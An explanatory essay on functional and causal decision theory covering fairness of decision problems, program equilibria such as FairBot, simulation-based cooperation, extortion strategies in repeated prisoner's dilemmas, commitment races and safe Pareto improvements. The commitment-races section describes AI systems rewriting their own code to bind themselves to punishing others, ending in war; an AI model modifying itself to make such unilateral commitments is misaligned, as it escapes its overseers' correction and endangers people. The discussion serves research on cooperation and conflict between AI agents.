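When faced with the argument that one-boxers get rich, Lewis, like Gibbard and Harper, replied that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. A defender of CDT can say the same about the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such arrangements are possible. A predictor could reward exactly the people who always take the alphabetically first option, and this would be no reason to follow that rule. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a more hostile critique, describes a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that one can construct such a world for any theory, which is why supporters of FDT claim only that it wins in "fair" problems.

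Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor punishes people for taking both boxes, whatever their reasons, and not for following CDT. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Schwarz replies that this depends on what "depends" means. Defenders of CDT will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

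A more neutral way to check part of the claim is to ask whether two agents who would behave alike always receive the same treatment, however they reach their decisions. The predictor who rewards alphabetical choosers fails this check, and so does the government. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail passes, because she would leave a proud CDT agent alone just as readily as an FDT agent. She rewards people for being disposed to refuse, not for rejecting CDT. A defender of CDT can call this rewarding irrationality only if he has already decided that refusing is irrational.

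However, passing the check doesn't guarantee that FDT will win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The game gives the same treatment to people who act alike, but that agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to the agent, but they have no general definition of fairness that excludes it.

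The success of refusers also does not show that refusing is rational when a demand arrives. As Parfit objected to Gauthier, a disposition can be worth acquiring even if it is not rational to act on. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one we hoped she would never learn. Parfit could agree that this would be strange and still deny that it makes such a theory false.

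*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to get past this disagreement by dropping the claim that these recommendations come from a theory of rational choice. It keeps the recommendations but explains them by a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self". Ann could then agree with MacAskill that paying is the better option for her now and still refuse, much as she might keep a promise she would be better off breaking. Even a causal decision theorist could agree with her refusal, if Ann cares enough about cooperating with her past self.

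## What choosing a policy does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A policy of refusing protects Ann because the blackmailer examines it before deciding whether to threaten her. Likewise, choosing a whole policy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma helps only if the other player's policy depends in some way on one's own. Two players who choose their policies independently and correctly anticipate each other's choice do no better than backward induction predicts.

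### Policies without a link

If Ann's and Bob's policies for 100 rounds are best replies to each other, both players end up defecting in all 100 rounds. As the discussion of backward induction showed, whoever cooperated last would have done better by defecting from that round on. The same holds if the policies include random moves, because the argument then applies to the last round in which either player has any chance of cooperating.

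Tit for tat shows how cooperation unravels. If Ann and Bob both play tit for tat, they get 200 each, but Ann could get 201 by defecting in the last round. If she plans to do that, Bob gets 200 by defecting in the last two rounds but 199 by defecting only in the last. Ann then does best to start defecting in round 98, and so on back to the first round.

A CDT agent that ranks whole policies is in the same position, because in an ordinary causal graph its policy does not influence the other player's. Two such agents may still cooperate for a while if they are unsure of each other, but CDT agents that choose one act at a time may do so too.

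### A policy that the other player can see

Suppose Bob binds himself to tit for tat for all 100 rounds, and Ann sees him do it. Her best reply, as before, is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns her 201. Bob gets 99 × 2 + 0 = 198. They cooperate for 99 rounds because Bob is bound to a policy that is not a best reply to Ann's. He would get 199 if he could defect in the last round too, but he has given up that option.

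Bob gains by leaving himself open to exploitation in round 100. If he had committed to playing tit for tat for 99 rounds and then defecting in the last, Ann would have had no reason to cooperate in round 99. She would have defected in the last two rounds, and he would have ended with 197.

A CDT agent in Bob's place would welcome the chance to bind itself before the first round, because doing so causes Ann to cooperate. (Tit for tat isn't the most profitable policy he could show her, if he cares only about his own total.)

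### Exact copies

If Ann and Bob are exact deterministic copies, they make the same first move. Each then sees the same history from their own side, so they make the same move in every later round too. In each round they therefore get either 2 each or 1 each. An agent that takes logical dependence into account will cooperate in all 100 rounds, including the last, and both copies will end with 200.

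Logical dependence alone explains the cooperation here. An agent that took it into account but chose one act at a time would find in round 100 that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, and backward induction would then lead it to cooperate in every earlier round. Two copies that choose whole policies but recognise only physical causes will defect, as strangers would, unless they trace both policies to a common physical origin, such as the professor's whiteboard in Barnett's example.

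### Programs that read each other

Players who are not copies can also get 200 each if each can inspect how the other will decide. Suppose Ann and Bob each write a computer program that plays for them and can read the other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the idea with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In a 100-round version, two such programs earn 200 each. A player who submits a different program against this one faces defection in every round and gets at most 100.

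Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that some set of independent strategies would produce, provided each player gets at least what the others could hold him down to (as stated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). This includes the payoffs of mutual defection, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

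Ann doesn't need a new decision theory to submit the matching program. Her choice of program causally affects what Bob's program does, so CDT recommends it as a precommitment. But Critch points out that when the program runs, it produces its decision only after the other program has read its code, which is how it benefits from cooperating. A CDT agent still free to choose at that point would defect. Critch concludes that CDT is not an adequate framework for algorithms that reason about each other's code, which may be true, though CDT can still handle the programmer's choice.

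If Bob adds a comment to his copy of the matching program, or writes the same program in another language, the two programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

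Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is hard to guess because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The formal system can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

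Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different proof systems. These FairBots can search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that they also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

The same logic can produce mutual defection. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because the statement "both defect" would be true if it were provable.

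FairBot also gives up a higher payoff by cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds a second proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

Proofs of this kind may be impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues describe an alternative by Oesterheld, a program that runs the other program instead of analysing it. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Without the random chance of cooperating, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Against this program, a constant defector gets 3 with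 probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average, while a constant cooperator gets 2. Cooperation is therefore the better reply if ε is below one half.

More recently, researchers have let language models write or interpret the policies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submit Python programs that read each other's code in games including the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The models learned to write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player instead writes its policy in ordinary language, and a language model reads both texts and decides whether the first player splits a sum with the second or keeps it all. The players then swap roles. With a sum of 60, a player's total from the two turns is about 7.5 for keeping while the other splits, 6.9 if both split, 4.1 if both keep, and 3.4 for splitting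 while the other keeps, which is the ranking of outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a tournament of nine policies, the one that scored highest shares if and only if the other player would share with it. The policy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. When the winning policy meets itself, its rule allows both players to share or both to take, and the language model chose sharing. But the tournament favoured the winner in two ways. Most of the other policies were also conditional cooperators, and a player gained about five times as much when the other shared as it lost by sharing itself, compared with twice as much at the standard payoffs.

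### A simulation as an earlier round

Some decision theorists argue that a single game is in a sense a repeated one. A player predicts how a game will go by considering similar games, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These imagined games can serve as earlier rounds. If Bob works out that Ann would defect in them, he can defect in the real game in response, so the two can play something like tit for tat even if they have never met.

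*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes a version of this idea precise. Two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma, and then play it for real. Only the real game affects their payoffs. If the simulated agents have no simulation of their own to watch, the real agents defect, because having watched one tells them that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

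The result changes if the simulated agents can also watch a simulation, whose agents can watch another, and so on. At each level the device runs a further simulation with probability p, so the nesting eventually ends if p is below 1. An agent must now assign probability p to being in a simulation itself, however many simulations it has watched. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an open-ended repeated game with continuation probability p, in which the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

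Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. With probability 1 − p an agent is real, and defecting gains it 1. If it is in a simulation, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real players will each get 1 instead of 2. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is one half or more, as in the open-ended game. The device can also simulate a whole match of 100 rounds. An agent that defects in the last round still gains 1 if it is real, but if it is in a simulation, the real players each get 100 instead of 200. It should therefore cooperate even in that round if p is above 1/101.

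A CDT agent can accept this reasoning because an act inside a simulation causes the response outside it. Kovarik and colleagues stress that their result doesn't depend on the disputed answer to Newcomb's problem. The result requires that agents be unable to tell a simulation from reality. If the device has a known limit on the number of simulations, the game becomes equivalent to one with a known maximum length, and an agent that has watched the maximum number of simulations knows that it is real. The result also covers unfair equilibria, such as one in which an agent has to put up with exploitation whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten.

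The broader claim about imagined games is harder to defend. Ann and Bob can use them as earlier rounds only if they imagine much the same games in much the same order, and neither has an obvious way to ensure this. Even if they succeed, an endlessly repeated game has bad equilibria as well as good ones.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) arrives at cooperation by changing what counts as a best reply. He accepts that backward induction is valid for ideally rational players, but considers constant defection "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality" and concludes that the theory of the single game needs to change.

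An ordinary equilibrium assumes that the players' choices are independent. Spohn begins instead with a joint probability distribution over pairs of acts, which may contain any correlation. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player might choose has the highest expected utility *conditional on choosing it*. For Ann, this means that for every act a with positive probability and every alternative a′,

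Σ P(b | a) · U(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · U(a′, b)

where b ranges over Bob's acts, and the same must hold for Bob. (If a′ has probability zero, the conditional probability is undefined, so the official definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every pair of acts a positive probability and come ever closer to the equilibrium.)

The following distribution is a dependency equilibrium at the standard payoffs.

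| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability three quarters, so she expects 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability one quarter, so she expects 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. She may therefore choose either act, and the same is true of Bob. This is one of a family of equilibria, one for each x from 0 to 1, in which each player cooperates with probability x and expects 1 + x. Both players always defect when x = 0 and always cooperate when x = 1.

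Spohn himself set the idea aside for many years because it seemed to make no causal sense for Ann's choice to depend on Bob's while his depends on hers. His reply is that a common cause may have shaped both players' views of their situation, so that their decisions are correlated without either influencing the other. On this account, a player can still break the correlation and defect, but cooperating can be rational for players who preserve it.

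A defender of CDT will say that a common cause of the two decisions gives no reason to cooperate. If something has already shaped Bob's decision, Ann gains 1 by defecting, whatever he does. Spohn's answer relies on a larger theory, which the 2007 article only sketches. In that theory, an agent's model of a decision includes the decision situation as a cause of the act. The definition of dependency equilibrium also leaves open which equilibrium the players will be in, since every ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium too.

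If the last round of a repeated game can end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the players can make its outcome depend on what they did before. Someone who defects in round 98 gains 1 there but could lose 1 in each of the two remaining rounds. So if Spohn is right about single games, the backward induction argument loses its first step, and players also have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate in earlier rounds.

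*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea for learning agents. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper defines "embedded equilibria", inspired partly by Spohn, in which each policy is a best reply given such beliefs. In repeated games, the agents provably come close to such an equilibrium relative to their own beliefs, if those beliefs gave the truth some probability from the start. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is cooperative.

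### Players who are only similar

Few players are exact copies, so it matters how much similarity is enough to justify cooperating. For an evidential decision theorist in a single round, the threshold is a 75% chance of choosing alike, as noted earlier. It is less clear what functional decision theory (FDT) recommends, because a merely similar player may be running a different decision function.

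*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that FDT agents would defect in this case. Real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate the ideal theory, and two agents will almost certainly approximate it in different ways. In a graph of logical dependencies, each approximation has its own node, and the ideal theory has an arrow to each. If Ann supposes that her approximation outputs "cooperate", she changes her own node but not Bob's. Defecting then looks better by 1, as it does to a CDT agent. If she instead conditions on her output as evidence, she learns something about the ideal theory, and therefore about Bob's output. A version of FDT that uses conditional probability can therefore recommend cooperation when the two approximations are similar enough.

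The post considers several ways to rescue FDT. Two agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in hard ones. But they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in the same place. The post treats a decision function as a complete table of recommendations, so changing a single entry makes it a different function. Ann could also assign some probability to her and Bob running the same function. At the standard payoffs, this probability would have to be above one half for this to work, and according to the post it would be far smaller because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

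This standard of sameness seems too strict. We can infer from the display of one of Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators what the other will show for 6288 + 1048, even if their circuits differ and they disagree on some other sums. Ann's case likewise depends on whether the two approximations are bound to agree about this problem. A commenter objects more generally that logical nodes are practical devices for predicting what follows from a decision, and that the history of an agent's software doesn't determine where to put them. An agent could then use one node for two similar players, but this makes FDT's advice depend on a modelling choice for which it has no settled rule, much as MacAskill complained.

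The version that uses conditional probability has its own weakness, which is that similar agents may lose their reason to cooperate as they become more confident that the ideal theory recommends it. Suppose Ann and Bob each follow the theory's recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors. If Ann has no idea whether the theory recommends cooperating, her own choice is good evidence about Bob's. They will choose alike 82% of the time, so she should cooperate. But if she is already 99% sure that the theory recommends cooperating, Bob will cooperate with probability 90% if she cooperates and 83% if she defects. The difference is far below the 50 percentage points she needs, so she should defect. The post notes that its argument fails if something else Ann knows removes the correlation, and here her confidence about the ideal theory almost does so.

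Repetition makes similarity harder to rely on. If two players have an independent 99% chance of choosing alike in each round, they have a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mismatch. After a mismatch, one player remembers defecting against a cooperator and the other remembers cooperating with a defector, so even two copies running the same code might make different moves. An agent that counts logical dependence can handle this by choosing a policy for both positions in advance, such as returning to cooperation whichever of them defected. The post suggests the same approach for games in which the players' positions differ from the start. If the players are only similar, though, a mismatch is also evidence that they are less alike than they had thought, and a policy of forgiveness can't restore the lost correlation.

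## What happens when both sides choose policies

Visible tit for tat earns Bob 198 points over 100 rounds, but he can do better with a less friendly policy. Suppose he binds himself to defect in the first 40 rounds, and after that to cooperate only if Ann has cooperated in every round so far. Ann is a CDT agent and sees him do it. Her best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns her

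40 × 0 + 59 × 2 + 3 = 121

Constant defection would earn her only 100. Bob gets 40 × 3 + 59 × 2 + 0 = 238. He could demand more, and each further round in which she cooperates and he defects would raise his total by 1 and lower hers by 2. She would accept up to 50 such rounds (248 for him, 101 for her), but 51 would leave her with 99, less than constant defection would earn her.

The power to commit therefore helps an extortioner as well as a victim. But if Ann has committed to the same policy, both players defect for 40 rounds. Each then finds that the other hasn't cooperated, so both defect to the end and get 100 each.

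Suppose each player can either commit to this policy or wait. If only one commits, the other makes the best reply to the policy. If both wait, they cooperate in every round, perhaps because they are copies or have submitted matching programs. The table shows Ann's total first.

| | Bob waits | Bob binds himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann waits** | 200, 200 | 121, 238 |
| **Ann binds herself** | 238, 121 | 100, 100 |

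The best reply to a player who has bound himself is to give way, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The outcomes are ranked as in Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If Ann has to decide before she can see whether Bob has bound himself, and she gives that probability q, she expects 238(1 − q) + 100q from binding herself and 200(1 − q) + 121q from waiting. Binding herself is better if q is below 38/59, about 64%. If each player thinks there is an even chance that the other is bound, both bind themselves, and each gets 100 instead of the 200 they would have got if both had waited.

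### Extortion in small steps

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes policies for a repeated dilemma with no known end that are harder to notice than forty rounds of open defection. Under one of these policies, at the standard payoffs, Bob cooperates with probability 5/7 if Ann cooperated in the previous round and always defects if she defected.

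At these payoffs, a player's average per round is 1, minus the share of rounds in which he cooperates, plus twice the share in which the other player does. If Ann cooperates in a share y of the rounds, Bob cooperates in a share 5y/7 in the long run. Their averages are

Ann: 1 − y + 2(5y/7) = 1 + 3y/7

Bob: 1 − 5y/7 + 2y = 1 + 9y/7

Whatever Ann does, Bob's gain over the 1 point from mutual defection is three times hers. The more she cooperates, the more she gains, so her best reply is to cooperate every time. She then averages 1.43 and he averages 2.29, more than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation.

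Press and Dyson prove that a player can enforce a relation of this kind in any prisoner's dilemma. Writing s for a player's average and P for the payoff from mutual defection, the relation is

s(Bob) − P = χ · (s(Ann) − P)

where χ, the extortion factor, can be any number from 1 upwards. In the example, Bob can change the factor by replacing 5/7 with another probability c, which makes it (2 − c)/(2c − 1). At c = 1 the factor is 1 and he is playing tit for tat. As c falls towards one half, the factor grows without limit, but Ann's reward for cooperating shrinks to nothing. A longer memory doesn't help her, because any policy that uses one does exactly as well against Bob as some policy that doesn't.

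Ann has a reason to resist only if Bob might change his policy. Press and Dyson describe that case as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. If Bob has fixed his policy and stopped paying attention, resisting only costs her money. Two players who both use the 5/7 policy do badly, because each reciprocates only part of the other's cooperation until neither cooperates.

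### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents a round. Half the students faced an extortion policy with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The others faced a "generous" policy, which also rewards cooperation but isn't designed to earn more than the other player. In every version, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

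The extortion programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs. They averaged 19.2 cents a round with the higher factor and 20.8 with the lower one, while the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortion programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 among the rest. Against the extortion program with the higher factor, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9.

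The students may have resented the unfairness, or they may have hoped that the other player would relent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. The generous program again earned more in the version closest to the original. But when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortion program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 3. Neither the knowledge nor the extra rounds had this effect alone. The result fits Press and Dyson's view that people have no reason to resist an opponent who can't relent, though people may also care less about fairness when they are dealing with a machine.

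People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that in other games their attempts ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that when one player had more power than the other, powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't.

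### Blackmailers who ignore forecasts

An FDT agent pays a blackmailer who threatens everybody, because refusing wouldn't deter him. A blackmailer who understands this has a reason to threaten everybody.

In the photographs example, Bob demands $400, and publishing would cost Ann $1,000 and Bob $10. In the table, Ann's result comes first, and any forecast Bob makes is correct.

| | Ann refuses everyone | Ann pays only those who threaten everyone |
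|---|---|---|
| **Bob threatens everyone** | −$1,000, −$10 | −$400, +$400 |
| **Bob threatens only people he expects to pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bob learns that Ann has bound herself to refuse everyone, he does best to leave her alone. If Ann learns that Bob has bound himself to threaten everyone, she does best to pay. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each side prefers the one in which the other adapts. The chain store sought a reputation for toughness to make its competitors adapt. Binding oneself to threaten everyone is much riskier in Mechanical Blackmail, where carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. The policy is profitable there only if more than about 99.9% of victims give in.

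The same question arises when Bob demands 40 rounds of unreturned cooperation. If Ann refuses and defects throughout, she ends up 21 points worse off than if she gives in, and Bob ends up 138 points worse off. Suppose some extortioners would predict her refusal and play tit for tat instead, giving her a total of 201 points. Refusing is then the better policy if more than about 21% of the extortioners she might meet are of this kind.

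### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past misconduct created their current options. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, each therefore gains by committing first.

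An agent loses the race to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. It may learn of that commitment by working out what the other will do, even if the other hasn't made it yet. Thinking longer can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit while they still know very little.

The main example in *The Commitment Races problem* involves two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their modifications commit them to war.

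Reasonable people could differ in this way. Suppose Ann and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ann could gain at most $100 and Bob $50, so she gets $66.67 and he gets $33.33. If each has committed to the solution that gives them more, their demands add up to $116.67.

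Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that people can't easily make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system could make one by changing its code. He adds that reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an updateless agent would still enter the race, even though it needs no device to bind itself. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns about others can avoid a clash, but others can exploit that dependence. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to decide how far its actions should depend on such information. If two updateless agents each start with a 50% probability that the other will extort, both choose the extortionate policy in the Chicken table above, and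 neither changes course after learning about the other.

In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and still respond as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but answers that agents with different starting beliefs will want different responses, which may be incompatible. Soto thinks greater intelligence might not solve this, because cleverer agents get better at exploiting each other as well as at cooperating. Another commenter suggested that agents should be updateless about observations but not about their own calculations, so that thinking never puts them at a disadvantage. Soto doubts that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before thinking things through.

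*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that each side should not simulate the other until it has committed itself. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposal might prevent a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

### Telling a threat from an offer

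Anyone who plans to refuse threats has to be able to distinguish them from ordinary offers. A shopkeeper who keeps the bread unless Ann pays is also making a conditional demand, and if Ann refused every conditional demand, she could never buy anything.

One test compares how Ann fares if she refuses with how she would have fared if the other person had never approached her. Refusing the shopkeeper leaves her no worse off than if he had said nothing, while refusing Bob may cost her $1,000. But a blackmailer can pass this test by doing the harm first. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher releases the virus before asking for money. Refusing then leaves the victim no worse off than if the researcher had stayed silent, so the demand looks like an offer of rescue.

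A better test is what the other person would have done from the start if he had been sure she would refuse. The researcher would not have released the virus, so the demand is a threat. The shopkeeper would still have kept his bread. If a newspaper has offered Bob $300 for the photographs, he would have sold them to the newspaper anyway, so a binding promise to sell them to Ann instead is an ordinary offer. This test identifies the cases in which refusing prevents the harm.

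However, somebody who has bound himself to threaten everyone also passes this test, because he would have threatened Ann whatever he expected her to do. If she pays him for that reason, she gives other people a reason to bind themselves. She could ask instead whether he would have bound himself if he had known that she would refuse. To answer that, she needs to know his history, and it isn't clear how far back she should go. If his upbringing made him vengeful, for example, he may never have calculated whether to bind himself.

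Neither test settles whether the demand for 40 rounds of unreturned cooperation is a threat. If Bob would otherwise have defected throughout, he is offering Ann 121 instead of 100. If he would otherwise have played tit for tat, he is threatening to deprive her of the 201 she would have got. What he would have done depends on which other policies she would have refused. Ann can't simply refuse every policy that punishes defection, because tit for tat does that too. She needs some idea of a fair division, and Bob may have a different one.

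She can reduce the damage from such a disagreement by refusing only some of the time. If she accepts Bob's demand with probability 0.7, he expects 0.7 × 238 + 0.3 × 100 = 196.6, slightly less than the 198 he could get from visible tit for tat. He therefore gains nothing by making the demand, and if he makes it anyway because he thinks it is fair, they still avoid conflict most of the time.

### Making a clash less costly

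In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, a remedy that doesn't require the players to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that whether two people should play Chicken or take $5 each depends on how their game would turn out, which may be unknown. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this difficulty.

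*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

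Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The extra value comes from a third option, in which the second player concedes and the payoffs are 8 and 0. He would never concede on his own, because swerving always gives him more. Under a binding contract, the players choose "dare" or "swerve" only as tokens, and the contract then determines their real moves and any payment. If the first player chooses "dare" and the second chooses "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3. If both choose "dare", a lottery has them really dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

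Because all the payoffs change in the same proportion, a player who would have dared in the original game still has the same reason to dare. The players can therefore expect the new game to go as the original would have, and no outcome is worse for either of them. If they had made only the crash less harmful, daring would have become more attractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that contracts with outside parties make a safe improvement possible in almost any game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

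A "surrogate goal" applies a similar idea to threats. Ann might make herself as willing to pay to keep a worthless drawing secret as she is to keep the photographs secret. If publishing the drawing is cheaper for Bob, he will threaten that instead. She pays as often as before, but when she refuses, she loses nothing she originally cared about. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) points out that people who expect conflict to harm them less may make higher demands. If Bob thinks Ann will refuse more often once only a drawing is at stake, he will keep threatening to publish the photographs.

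In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), the players' programs can renegotiate. Each program makes its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs allow it, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, under certain assumptions no player ends up worse off than by giving in completely. In the Chicken table for the repeated dilemma, each player would then get at least 121 after a clash instead of 100.

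These remedies make a commitment race less destructive, but agents who rush into one may commit too early to use them. According to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Functional decision theory in an evolving population

A policy that wins against one opponent may fail as it becomes common. Extortioners do badly against each other, and Hilbe and colleagues note that more cooperative players can easily take over a population of them. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated single prisoner's dilemmas to test whether FDT would spread. The payoffs were 10, 7, 4 and 1, the standard ones on a different scale.

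The simulation began with 10,000 agents, split equally among FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors stood in for CDT agents. Before each game, an agent received a signal of the other's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents had an expected score of 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and the FDT agents came to dominate.

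When the signal was 60% accurate or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but at about 65% accuracy they eventually took over. The difference comes from the same threshold of one half as before. In a population divided equally between FDT agents and defectors, an FDT agent who receives the FDT signal can calculate the probability that the other player is also an FDT agent and has received the same signal. This probability is 51% when signals are 65% accurate and 45% when they are 60% accurate.

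FDT also took over when defectors began with a large majority, but only with the help of random mutation. The FDT agents didn't start cooperating until the two groups were about equal in size, and without mutation the defectors kept a majority of about nine to one.

Topper also simulated Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and FDT agents quickly replaced CDT agents. In another simulation, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population. The CDT agents in the guessing game ignored one another when estimating the average, which Topper admits was a shallow way to model them.

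The simulation included no blackmail, no repeated games and no agents that could bind themselves, so it doesn't test FDT against extortioners. It also doesn't show that FDT spreads because of its reasoning, since a simple rule of cooperating with anyone who gives the FDT signal would have done equally well in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents also couldn't fake the signals. In a population of only FDT agents with 90% accurate signals, each agent averages 6.7 points a game, but a defector who could imitate their signal would average 9.4.
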